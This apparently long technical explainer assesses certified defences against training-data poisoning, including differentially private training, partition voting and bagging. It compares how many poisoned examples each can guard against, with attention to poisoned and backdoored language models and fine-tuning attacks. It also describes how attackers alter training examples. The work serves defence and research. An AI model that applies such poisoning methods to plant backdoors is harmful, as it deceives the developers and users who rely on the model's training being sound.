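H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and tr(H) adds up the curvature over all directions. The formula ignores the distortion from clipping. The first term is progress, and the last is the damage from noise. Halving η halves the progress and quarters the damage, but the model needs more steps, and every step uses up some of the privacy budget.

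Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient, but they also include each example more often. For σ well above 1, the noise per parameter at a given privacy level μ is C√T/(Nμ), where N is the number of training examples and T is the number of steps. For a fixed number of passes over the data, quadrupling the batch size halves the noise and cuts the number of steps to a quarter.

Developers can use larger batches and keep the number of steps constant by training for more epochs, which takes more computation. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* (2022) reports an ImageNet experiment with batches 64 times as large and 640 epochs of training instead of 10. Accuracy stayed at about 57%, while ε fell from 980 million to 67,000. The drop shows how much batch size affects ε, although 67,000 is still too high to provide meaningful privacy.

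Small datasets benefit less from larger batches. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 without adding epochs. This helped in 80% of their experiments on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, but did not help on EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photographs of retinas. The researchers suspect that the model took too few steps on the smaller dataset.

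### From ε = 8 to ε = 0.01

The table shows how much Gaussian noise stricter budgets require at δ = 10⁻⁵ when the dataset and number of steps stay the same.

| ε | μ | Noise in the average gradient, relative to ε = 8 | Certified radius if p stays at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 51 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 0.0041 | about 400 | about 570 |

Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 0.1 makes the noise 51 times as large, while clipping still limits the signal. To keep the average gradient no noisier than before, the developer would need 51 times as many examples or would have to cut the number of steps by a factor of about 2,600.

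If the extra noise makes the models disagree, p falls and the radius is smaller than the last column suggests.

### Measured accuracy at ε = 1 and above

Google DeepMind (2022) trained a private 40-layer image classifier that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without extra data, compared with a previous best of 71.7%. At ε = 1, the same approach reached only 56.8%.

Mokhtari and colleagues trace the improvement to five techniques, including large batches and averaging each image's gradient over several altered copies. Together these had raised accuracy on a CIFAR-10 validation set from 50.8% to 79.7%, but the results were mixed when Mokhtari and colleagues tried them on medical images. They credit the best CIFAR-10 results without pretraining data to a later method, which first trains the network on synthetic images generated by random processes.

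Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report much higher accuracy without pretraining, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. But their method treats the labels as public and protects only the images. An attacker who poisons the data can choose the labels too, so this guarantee can't replace ordinary differential privacy in a poisoning certificate.

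Public pretraining improves accuracy more than any of these techniques. In Mokhtari and colleagues' comparison, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained classifier on privately generated versions of CIFAR-10, and the classifier's accuracy did not fall significantly as ε varied.

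On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 that Google researchers had pretrained on photographs of places reached 47.9% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 75% for the same network trained without privacy. Google DeepMind did far better by pretraining on a large internal image collection. Its fine-tuned models reached 86.7% at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5. The best model trained without privacy at the time reached 91%.

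Private training loses little accuracy in these results, but CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain everyday objects, much like the public pretraining images. Mokhtari and colleagues chose medical images because they differ more from the pretraining images. The table gives their results for EyePACS, where the task is to grade diabetic eye disease. The scores are AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. Guessing scores 50%.

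| Model | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | none | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Small network on fixed image features | none | 63.7% | 66.4% | 66.6% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Wide-ResNet, last layer only | ImageNet | 67.7% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| Wide-ResNet, all layers | ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

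The best model in the table loses less than 3 points between no privacy and ε = 8, but 10 points between ε = 3 and ε = 1. The best published result without privacy is 95.1%, far higher than this model's. On the larger chest X-ray dataset, the small network without pretraining loses only 1.5 points between ε = 8 and ε = 1, which fits the rule that noise falls as the number of examples grows.

Public pretraining also leaves a gap in a poisoning guarantee, because the certificate doesn't cover the public data.

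VaultGemma avoids this gap because Google trained it privately from the start. Sinha and McKenna judge it about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. According to their scaling laws, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Extending the guarantee to 250 poisoned documents by adding noise alone would reduce quality further.

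### What is known below ε = 1

Mokhtari and colleagues propose ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8 as standard settings because these span the range researchers usually consider. Covering 250 changes requires a much smaller budget, about ε = 0.016 with δ = 0. Google DeepMind's ImageNet result at ε = 0.5 is unusual among the benchmarks, and it relies on heavy pretraining.

The CIFAR-10 experiment in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* goes further, to ε ≈ 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The researchers froze the pretrained network's batch normalisation layers, so the layers kept using statistics from pretraining. Ordinary batch normalisation combines information across the examples in a batch, which breaks the limit on each example's influence. Freezing the layers gave much better accuracy than group normalisation, the usual substitute in private training.

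The federated learning experiments by Xie and colleagues are the best source on how accuracy and certificates change together as ε falls.

### How many attackers could Xie and colleagues certify against?

In their experiments on user-level guarantees, Xie and colleagues divided images from MNIST and CIFAR among 200 simulated users and selected 20 or 40 users per round. For a third task, they used tweets from 805 accounts and selected 10 accounts per round.

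Each of their main tests had two possible labels (the digits 0 and 1, airplanes and birds, or positive and negative tweets), so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The CIFAR model was pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related public dataset, and private training lasted one round for CIFAR and three for the others. For each budget, the researchers trained 1,000 models and averaged the models' confidence in each label to calculate certificates.

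For each task, the largest certifiable number of malicious users peaked at an intermediate budget:

| Task | ε with the largest certified number of users | Accuracy at about that ε | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.63 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Airplanes and birds | 0.15 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Tweets | 0.22 | 55.3% | 64.3% |

On handwritten digits, the guarantee covered at most about four attackers among the 200 users, at ε = 0.63, though the paper also reports about five at ε ≈ 0.4. The researchers equate five users to about 1,250 poisoned images. On airplanes and birds, the budget that certified against the most attackers removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. On tweets, the corresponding budget left the model only five points better than guessing.

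The largest certified attack size may apply to only a few test images. The next table shows how many airplane and bird images were both correctly classified and certified at several attack sizes, averaged over 100 models.

| ε | Accuracy without an attack | Certified at k = 2 | Certified at k = 3 | Certified at k = 5 | Certified at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.05% | 17.65% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
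| 0.65 | 87.35% | 28.15% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.45% | 37.75% | 11.45% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.85% | 0.35% | 0% |

With 2 malicious users out of 200, the best of these settings certified fewer than half of the test images. With 10, none of the settings certified any images. But when the researchers ran four attacks with 10 malicious users, the averaged models at ε = 0.53 classified 84.65% to 86.65% of the images correctly.

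Averaging models also hides some of the accuracy loss. At ε = 0.53, single models reached 78.6% accuracy on average, about eight points less than 100 models averaged together, because averaging cancels part of the noise. A defender who wants this benefit has to use all 100 models for predictions, and their privacy budgets add up because each model reveals something about the training data. In an example from Xie and colleagues, 70 models at ε = 0.145 use a total budget of about 10 and certify against at most about four malicious users at 80% confidence.

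In the experiments on guarantees for single images, ten users each ran DP-SGD on their own data. On handwritten digits, the researchers could certify against at most about 12 poisoned images, with the best budget at ε ≈ 0.36. For airplanes and birds, the best budget was ε ≈ 0.65, which gave 81.4% accuracy, compared with 91.2% without privacy. Halving that budget to 0.32 reduced accuracy to 62.3%.

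These maximum numbers are calculated as if the average confidence over 1,000 models were exact. To allow for sampling error at 99% confidence, the researchers had to lower the top label's score and raise the runner-up's by 4.8 percentage points each, which reduced the largest certified numbers further.

Xie and colleagues also tested all ten classes of both image datasets. They chose larger budgets to keep the CIFAR models reasonably accurate, and the certified numbers were small.

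### Why the certified radius peaks

The radius peaks where the gain from a smaller ε balances the loss from a lower p.

Xie and colleagues' results for handwritten digits make it possible to work through an example. Suppose an image has the same probability of a correct label as the model's average accuracy. With top-label probability p₁ and runner-up probability p₂, their full condition is

k < (1/2ε) · ln[(p₁ + d)/(p₂ + d)], where d = δ/(e^ε − 1)

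These experiments used δ = 0.0029. At ε = 0.63, accuracy was 97.42%, so p₁ is 0.9742, p₂ is 0.0258 and d is 0.0033. The ratio in brackets is 33.6 and its logarithm is 3.51. Dividing by 1.26 gives a limit of 2.8, so the image is certified against two malicious users.

At ε = 0.42, accuracy was 89.15%. The wrong label is about four times as likely as before, at 10.85%, so the logarithm falls to 2.06. Dividing by 0.84 gives a limit of 2.5. With unchanged probabilities, the smaller ε would have raised the limit by half, but the loss of agreement more than cancels this gain. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

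| ε | Correct label | Wrong label | k must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.93 | 99.72% | 0.28% | 0.4 |
| 1.85 | 99.59% | 0.41% | 1.5 |
| 0.87 | 98.86% | 1.14% | 2.5 |
| 0.63 | 97.42% | 2.58% | 2.8 |
| 0.42 | 89.15% | 10.85% | 2.5 |
| 0.28 | 72.79% | 27.21% | 1.7 |

This simple calculation peaks at the same budget Xie and colleagues found. Their largest certified number is higher than 2 because the models are more confident about easy images than about average ones.

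Better accounting would raise the limits but might not move the peak. If the noise made neighboring datasets exactly as hard to tell apart as two bell curves at each of these budgets, the limit would be about 3.7 at ε = 1.85, 6.4 at ε = 0.63 and 3.8 at ε = 0.28.

A peak does not always occur. In the earlier noisy-count example, the formula certifies "no alarm" against any k below 50 at every ε, because more noise makes a false alarm more likely but also hides each added example better, and the two effects cancel exactly.

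Neural networks differ from the noisy count at both low and high noise. With little noise, the models' predictions already agree on almost every input, and accuracy on handwritten digits stays near 99.7%. Weakening privacy further therefore lowers the radius without a compensating gain in p. With a lot of noise, the optimiser makes less progress at every step, and the final model is worse than a good model with noise added at the end. Better training can move the peak, because a method that reaches the same accuracy with more noise would allow a smaller ε and a larger radius.

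Xie and colleagues found that no clipping method was best on all three tasks, even at the same ε. A better method for a given dataset keeps a larger gap between the top two labels, which improves the certificate without changing the privacy guarantee.

### Adding enough noise for a whole group

A developer could also choose the noise to protect a group of k examples directly. In the CIFAR-10 example, covering 250 changes would require a σ of about 15. The noise vector would then be about 390 times as long as the longest possible signal, and p would probably not stay at 0.99.

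Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, call the worst-case group privacy bound "utility-draining". Pufferfish privacy generalises differential privacy to protect any chosen secret, such as a fact about many related records, under stated assumptions about how the data arose. Changing such a secret could alter many training examples at once. Their method limits how far the change can move each training step under those assumptions, so it can add less noise than a method designed for the worst possible group.

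This reduction in noise is unlikely to carry over to poisoning. The method can use less noise because it assumes that some datasets cannot occur. An attacker who writes the poisoned examples can create one of those datasets, so a certificate against every attack of size k has to cover the worst case.

### Rare classes and rarely stated facts suffer first

Average accuracy can stay high even when a model learns almost nothing about a small group. If a class makes up 1% of the test set, misclassifying every example in it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

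If a class has m training examples, about mB/N of them appear in each batch, and clipping limits their combined contribution to mBC/N. Over T steps, these contributions add up to at most TmBC/N on average. The noise in any one direction partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only to √T · σC. The maximum signal from the class, measured in standard deviations of the accumulated noise, is therefore √T · mB/(Nσ), which is mμ when σ is well above 1.

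| Examples in the group | Signal at μ = 0.0477 (CIFAR-10 example) | Signal at μ = 0.0093 (covers 250 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 239 | 47 |
| 500 | 24 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The signal from a full CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images stays far above the noise even at the stricter budget, but the signal from a subgroup of 50 images, such as an unusual type of airplane, falls below the noise. The model may still classify these images correctly if they resemble other airplanes, but it has little chance of learning anything found only in them.

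These are upper limits because they assume that the gradients of all examples in the group point in the same direction and are at the clipping limit. Clipping can further disadvantage small groups, because examples that a model still gets wrong tend to have larger gradients and so lose more of their signal. If a rare group is harder to learn, clipping affects its examples this way for longer.

Xie and colleagues found a related problem when users have different kinds of data. As they made the mix of labels more uneven across users, the largest certified number of attackers fell. The best budget for handwritten digits also fell, from ε ≈ 0.62 with evenly mixed data to 0.28 and 0.41 at two levels of unevenness. They attribute the smaller certificates mainly to a less accurate shared model, which has a narrower gap between its top two labels.

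For language models, the small groups include facts that appear in only a few documents. With VaultGemma's settings, the accumulated signal from a fact stated in ten training sequences is at most about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Reaching one standard deviation would take about 48 sequences. A widely repeated fact easily appears in more than that, but a more obscure one, such as the name of a small town's mayor, may not.

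The calculation is the same for poisoned and clean examples, so a budget that hides the effect of 250 poisoned documents also hides much of what a model could learn from 250 clean ones.

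## Do other certified defences reach realistic attack sizes?

Other certified defences do reach realistic attack sizes on easy tasks. Partition voting, which trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes a majority vote, can certify correct labels for 77% of handwritten digits against 300 poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, its best variants certify about a fifth of test images against 50 poisoned images, and none of the published settings discussed here can cover 250. Partition voting avoids the exponential loss of group privacy, but each model learns from a small share of the data, so on harder tasks the models are too inaccurate to agree.

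### How partition voting works

The best-known version is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020. As Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) describe it in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, the method has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of m partitions, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by m and takes the remainder.
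2. Train one model on each partition. Sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so that the same partition always produces the same model.
3. For a new input, let every model vote for a label and return the label with the most votes.

An inserted poison lands in one partition, so it can influence only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two. A prediction is therefore certified against k inserted poisons if the leading label is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes.

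A guarantee against 250 poisons requires the leading class to be 501 votes ahead, so the defender needs at least 501 models, even if they all vote the same way. If the defender splits CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 501 models, each gets about 100 images, or ten per class.

This certificate has practical advantages over one based on DP-SGD. The defender counts all the votes, so there is no probability p to estimate and no confidence level. Each example goes to only one model, so training all the models for a given number of epochs takes about as much computation as training one model of the same size on the whole dataset. Exact copies of an example land in the same partition, so an attacker who inserts 20 identical copies can change only one vote, though slightly different copies could land in different partitions and change more.

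### Tens of poisons on CIFAR-10, hundreds on digits

The table shows the results that Wang and colleagues report for DPA. GTSRB is a collection of photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.9% | 95.8% | 92.1% at k = 100; 77.1% at 300; 61.8% at 400 |
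| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.2% | 70.2% | 46.4% at k = 10; 19.4% at 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.8% | 34.0% at k = 20; 13.6% at 50 |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 74.5% | 88.8% | 74.2% at k = 10; 14.3% at 24 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 34.7% | 55.6% | 38.2% at k = 10; 17.2% at 25 |

Handwritten digits are so simple that a model trained on 50 of them is right about three times out of four. When 1,200 such models vote, the winning label leads by more than 600 votes on most test images. That lead protects against as many poisons as most published attacks have needed, although those attacks were on harder tasks.

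On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 200 images is right only 35% of the time, so about 88 of the 250 models would choose the correct label for a typical image. If the other 162 votes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each would get 18, and the lead of 70 votes would certify the prediction against 34 poisons. Even a unanimous vote could certify it against only about 125.

More partitions raise the maximum radius but leave less data for each model. With 50 partitions, the vote is right on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and no radius can exceed about 25. With 250 partitions, accuracy falls to 56%, but some images have a radius above 50.

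These figures count images certified one at a time, but an attacker may need different poisons for different images. For a single poison and 50 partitions on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues certified 67.9% of images individually but guaranteed an overall accuracy of 68.8%. Damaging the model in general is therefore somewhat harder than certified accuracy suggests.

### Getting more from the same votes

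DPA's guarantee is based on the worst case, in which every poison moves a vote from the leading class to the runner-up. Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, makes this case less likely by letting each example influence several models. It splits the data into m·d small parts and copies each part into d of m·d training sets. Each model still trains on 1/m of the data, and each poison still reaches 1/m of the models.

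The attacker can no longer choose the affected models individually, because each poison affects a group of them. A poison narrows the leader's margin over the runner-up by two votes for each affected model that voted for the leader, by one for each that voted for a third label, and by none for each that already voted for the runner-up. Few groups consist entirely of models that voted for the leader, so the average poison does less damage.

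*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead uses votes for labels that have no chance of winning. The first round picks the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

Suppose 40 of 100 models label a photograph "stop", 30 choose "speed limit" and three other signs get ten votes each. In an ordinary vote, five poisons could create a tie. If 20 of the 30 remaining models prefer "stop" to "speed limit", the second round is 60 to 40, and creating a tie would take ten poisons. The certificate must also cover attacks on the first round, such as pushing "stop" out of the top two, but in this example those also take at least ten poisons.

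The table compares the methods at large attack sizes, with 1,200 partitions for MNIST and 250 for CIFAR-10. The variants of DPA in the table all train 16 times as many models as DPA itself. The method in the last row trains 16 models on each partition with different random seeds and averages their scores before the vote.

| Method | MNIST, k = 300 | MNIST, k = 400 | MNIST, k = 500 | CIFAR-10, k = 20 | CIFAR-10, k = 50 |
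|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 77.1% | 61.8% | not reported | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 78.9% | 62.4% | 32.0% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 80.3% | 65.3% | 36.8% | 40.7% | 20.5% |
| DPA with 16 models per partition and run-off | 81.8% | 69.7% | 44.8% | 39.5% | 19.8% |

The run-off needs no extra training. On one graphics card, Rezaei and colleagues trained the 250 CIFAR-10 models for DPA in about 3 hours, while Finite Aggregation took 47.3 hours.

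The reported gain over Finite Aggregation is much larger, at almost 28 percentage points, for CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and 32 models per partition. Certified accuracy there is 47.6% at 20 poisons, compared with 27.5% for 16 models per partition. On GTSRB, the same doubling adds less than half a percentage point, so the CIFAR-10 result needs confirmation. In any case, a defence with 50 partitions cannot certify against more than about 25 poisons.

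### Why the loss is linear

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves that partition voting is itself a form of differential privacy. A training procedure that picks one of the m partitions at random and trains only on it is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 1/m, because one changed example affects the result only if the procedure picks the partition containing that example, which happens with probability 1/m. For k changes, ε is still 0 and δ is k/m.

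The group privacy formula gives the same result. Its additive term is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), and when ε is 0, every term in the brackets equals 1. The formula then becomes

P_k ≤ P₀ + k/m

Under DP-SGD, each poisoned example can slightly influence every training run, and these effects multiply together. Partition voting confines each poisoned example to one model, which it can influence without limit, so the effects only add. The table shows how far the probability of a wrong label can rise from 1%.

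| Changes (k) | Group privacy, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 | Partition voting, 250 partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 5% |
| 39 | 49.4% | 16.6% |
| 50 | no limit | 21% |
| 100 | no limit | 41% |
| 122 | no limit | 49.8% |

Group privacy gives the tighter limit for small attacks and is much better at keeping unlikely outcomes unlikely. But a majority certificate only has to keep the wrong labels below 50%, and partition voting can do that against three times as many changes as group privacy can.

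The equal starting point of 1% makes partition voting look better than it is, because its models are trained on only 200 CIFAR-10 images each and are wrong 65% of the time on average. DP-SGD trains every model on the whole dataset, but the noise it adds makes the models less accurate.

Partition voting also offers almost no privacy in the usual sense. With 250 partitions, δ is 1/250 for a single change, far above the values recommended for protecting people's records. In practice, the defender uses all m models, so every record influences one of them.

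### Random samples and limited alterations

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed partition. The simplest certificate treats every model whose sample contains a poisoned image as fully under the attacker's control. Suppose 250 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and each model draws 100 images with replacement. The probability that a sample contains no poisoned images is (1 − 250/50,000)^100, or 60.6%, so under this certificate the attacker controls 39.4% of the vote on average.

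With partitions of 100 images, the attacker could place the 250 poisons in 250 different partitions and control half of the votes. If the samples are random instead, some poisons share a sample, and the extra ones don't give the attacker another vote. When all votes agree, the guarantee could therefore cover up to 345 poisons instead of about 250.

But the defender must estimate the vote shares from a finite number of random samples. In the published results that Wang and colleagues compare, DPA certified over 46% of CIFAR-10 images against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20. Bagging and a related method certified less than 40% and 25%, with a 0.1% chance of error. The comparison isn't exact, because the bagging certificates cover a somewhat broader class of attacks.

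Rose and Oprea add noise to the sampled images and assume a limit on how far the attacker can alter each one. The noise may then make a slightly altered image hard to distinguish from the original, so a sample that contains it is only partly compromised. If the attacker can move an image by a distance r and the noise has standard deviation s, one poisoned image can change the probability of any outcome by at most 2Φ(r/2s) − 1.

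The MNIST experiments used s = 0.5. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of r = 1 is equivalent to turning a single black pixel white. At that distance the formula gives 68%, so a sample with one poison counts as 68% compromised. At r = 2 it gives 95%, which is almost as bad as losing the whole sample. This matches the experimental results, where the certified radius was much larger than that of plain bagging at r = 1 but close to it at r = 2.

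Within this limit, the method can reach realistic attack sizes on an easy task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. Rose and Oprea certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned (about 260 of roughly 13,000 images), even when the attacker could also add a small trigger to the test image. An earlier defence that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling gave no useful certificates beyond 0.5%.

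This result assumes the attacker can only make small changes to existing images and cannot change their labels. An attacker who writes new web pages has neither restriction. The method also needs a lot of compute, since it uses 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### What would this cost for a language model?

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing this data among 501 models would give each about 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, far too small to be useful.

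Training a separate model on each partition is less impractical with a larger dataset. VaultGemma's training mixture has 13 trillion tokens, or about 26 billion for each of 501 models. That would be enough for models with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly more than VaultGemma itself has. Training them all for one pass over their data would take about a third of the computation used for VaultGemma, because private training needs huge batches and VaultGemma's training made about four passes. If the developer assigned whole documents to partitions, each poisoned document would count as one change instead of affecting 2.64 sequences on average.

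Running the models would be a bigger problem. Generating each token would require votes from 501 models with about 650 billion parameters in total, and the output might be little better than one small model's. The vote would also have to be unanimous to guarantee the result against 250 poisons, but ordinary text often has several reasonable next words. If the leading word typically got 70% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the developer would need 1,002 models, each trained on half as much data.

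Fine-tuning is a more realistic use. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on Llama, the attack succeeded 50% of the time with about 20 poisons among 100,000 examples. Certifying against 20 poisons takes at least 41 models, each trained on about 2,400 examples. Some of the attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisons, and certifying against that many takes at least 181 models with about 550 examples each. All the models would start from the same pretrained model, so a poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

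Ghitu and Wicker (2026) apply partition voting to fine-tuned language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. According to their review, earlier certified defences for language models dealt with related problems such as text classification, and none directly certified generated text against poisoned training data.

Text generation is harder to certify than classification because each word depends on the words before it. A certificate for the tenth word doesn't hold if the attacker can change the third. A passage is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if every word in it is certified, and only up to the attack size that its least robust word is certified to withstand.

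Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, where no word can change, from validity, where the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to certify. Suppose 11 of 20 models choose "You" as the next word, eight choose "To" and one chooses a harmful word. Two poisons are enough to change the output from "You" to "To". Even a tie for first place takes at least six poisons for the harmful word, because it has to catch up with both "You" and "To". To produce a harmful phrase, the attacker has to win the vote for every word in it.

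The experiments used 20 partitions and attacks of up to nine poisons, the largest number that a vote of 20 models can cover with certainty. At nine poisons, more than 90% of outputs had a validity certificate over stretches of 20 or more tokens. For models trained on human preferences, the stability certificates covered eight tokens.

They also report validity certificates for tool calls, in which a model uses other software. These certificates cover changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset, which would be 250 changes in a dataset of 50,000 examples. A tool call is often a choice among a few valid options, so it is closer to classification than free text is.

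Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that the time needed to run many models is still an unsolved problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces this time but weakens the certificates.

### What only k examples can teach

Any certificate against k changed examples also limits what a model can learn. Suppose only ten documents in the training data name the mayor of a small town, and the model answers a question about the mayor with a certified radius of ten. Deleting those documents is an attack of size ten, so the certificate guarantees that the model would give the same answer without them. If the model needed the documents for its answer, the radius would have to be below ten.

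This follows from the definition of a certificate, so better accounting or a different defence cannot avoid it. But it applies to each prediction separately, so a model can have a large radius for common knowledge and a small one for rare facts. With 501 partitions, ten documents about the mayor reach at most ten models. Those models' answer can still win if the other models' guesses are widely scattered, but its lead is at most ten votes, which certifies it against at most four poisoned documents.

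The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a general limit based on this idea. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable learner can predict the label with a fixed reliability. The conjecture is that, for every learner and every training set of N examples, an attacker can reduce the prediction to guesswork by changing a number of examples that is, on average, proportional to N/n. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples.

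If an attacker poisons N/n of N examples, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n clean examples then can't count on getting them from such a sample.

The paper proves the conjecture in three simplified settings. In the hardest, every input has an unrelated label that the learner can only memorise. With M equally common inputs, learning a particular label takes a number of examples proportional to M, because the input has to appear in the data at least once. A full dataset of N examples contains that input about N/M times, so the attacker only has to alter those copies. In the easiest setting, the learner can already group the inputs perfectly and only has to match each group with its label. In the third, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points.

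A more general argument considers two possible worlds in which the same input has different correct labels. If their data distributions differ by Δ (the largest difference in the probability of any event), telling the worlds apart takes at least about 1/Δ examples. An attacker can make a dataset from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing a share Δ of it on average, so the attack takes fewer changes when the worlds are harder to tell apart.

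None of this proves the conjecture for real image or language tasks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also argues that the conjecture overestimates the strength of attacks on a model's overall accuracy, because one set of poisons may not make many different predictions wrong at once. This objection doesn't apply to attacks on a single chosen input.

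If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible. With n examples per partition, there are N/n partitions, so a lead of a fixed fraction of the votes withstands a number of poisons proportional to N/n. Methods such as the run-off can improve the constant, but larger gains require more data or models that can learn from fewer examples.

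More training data would let the defence certify against more poisons. With ten times as many CIFAR-10 images and the same 200 images per model, the defender would have 2,500 models. If they voted in the same proportions as before, the certified accuracy of 13.6% at 50 poisons would hold at about 500. As with DP-SGD, a large enough dataset could make it possible to certify against attacks that need a nearly constant number of poisons as the dataset grows.

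More data-efficient learning has a similar effect. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* paper trained the CIFAR-10 models on automatically altered copies of their images, so they needed only half as many originals to reach about the same accuracy. DPA could then use twice as many partitions and tolerate about twice as many poisons at a similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, the number of poisons tolerated more than tripled.

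Doubling the attack size to 100 poisons for the 250-partition result would give a certified accuracy of about 14%. Reaching 250 poisons at that level would require 1,250 models that are each right 35% of the time after being trained on only 40 images, or four per class. A network pretrained on public images might achieve this, but the certificate would not cover those images.

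## Does a vacuous guarantee mean the model is undefended?

An attack can still fail when the guarantee is vacuous. In most published tests, attacks on differentially private models achieved much less than the theory allows. But many of those attacks were weak, and attacks designed to get around clipping did much better. The theoretical limit is most realistic for an attacker who can choose gradients directly, and probably too pessimistic for one who can only write training examples.

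### Attacks on simple private models

Ma and colleagues tested their theory by attacking two kinds of private learner, both simpler than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises. Output perturbation trains a model normally and then adds noise to its parameters. The researchers applied both methods to logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number.

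Their attacker changes k existing examples, adjusting the features step by step in the direction that most reduces the average cost J. For ridge regression, it also adjusts the labels. The version that generally worked best first runs a trial attack on the whole dataset, with a penalty for large changes, then picks the k examples that moved furthest and attacks only those.

The table shows the main results. The last column gives the theoretical floor, e^(−kε), as a share of the average cost on clean data.

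| Data | Learner | ε | Examples changed | Result | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 317 artificial points | logistic regression | 0.1 | 10 | average cost 3.43, no significant reduction | 37% |
| 317 artificial points | logistic regression | 0.1 | all 317 | average cost 1.20 | practically 0 |
| 310 spine patients | logistic regression | 0.1 | up to 100 | average cost below 0.69 | 0.005% at k = 100 |
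| 1,598 red wines | ridge regression | 1 | up to 100 | clear reduction in cost | practically 0 at k = 100 |

For the artificial points, the attacker wanted the model's two parameters to be close to (2.6, 0). For the patients, the attacker wanted the model to classify a small group with abnormal vertebrae as normal. A model that is undecided about them has a loss of 0.69, so a lower average means the attack tipped the model towards the wrong diagnosis. For the wines, the attacker wanted one of the worst to get a high rating.

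The attacks therefore worked, but the cost stayed above the theorem's lower bound. With ten changes, the theorem allows the attacker to remove 63% of the cost, but the actual attack removed little. When the attacker controls all 317 points, the theorem allows a cost of almost zero, but the actual cost was still above 1.

Most of that remaining cost came from the learner's own noise. Without noise, logistic regression on the fully poisoned data gives the parameters (2.21, 0.04). The cost is half the squared distance to the target, so it is only 0.08 there. The poisons had moved the typical model close to the target, and the noise scattered individual models around it. This scatter matters to an attacker who wants exact parameters but may not matter to one who only wants a wrong label.

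Ma and colleagues also raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 while keeping the number of changed artificial points at 100, and the cost moved closer to the floor. The floor was already about 0.005% of the clean cost at ε = 0.1, so it could barely fall further. The gap narrowed because the attack worked better with less noise.

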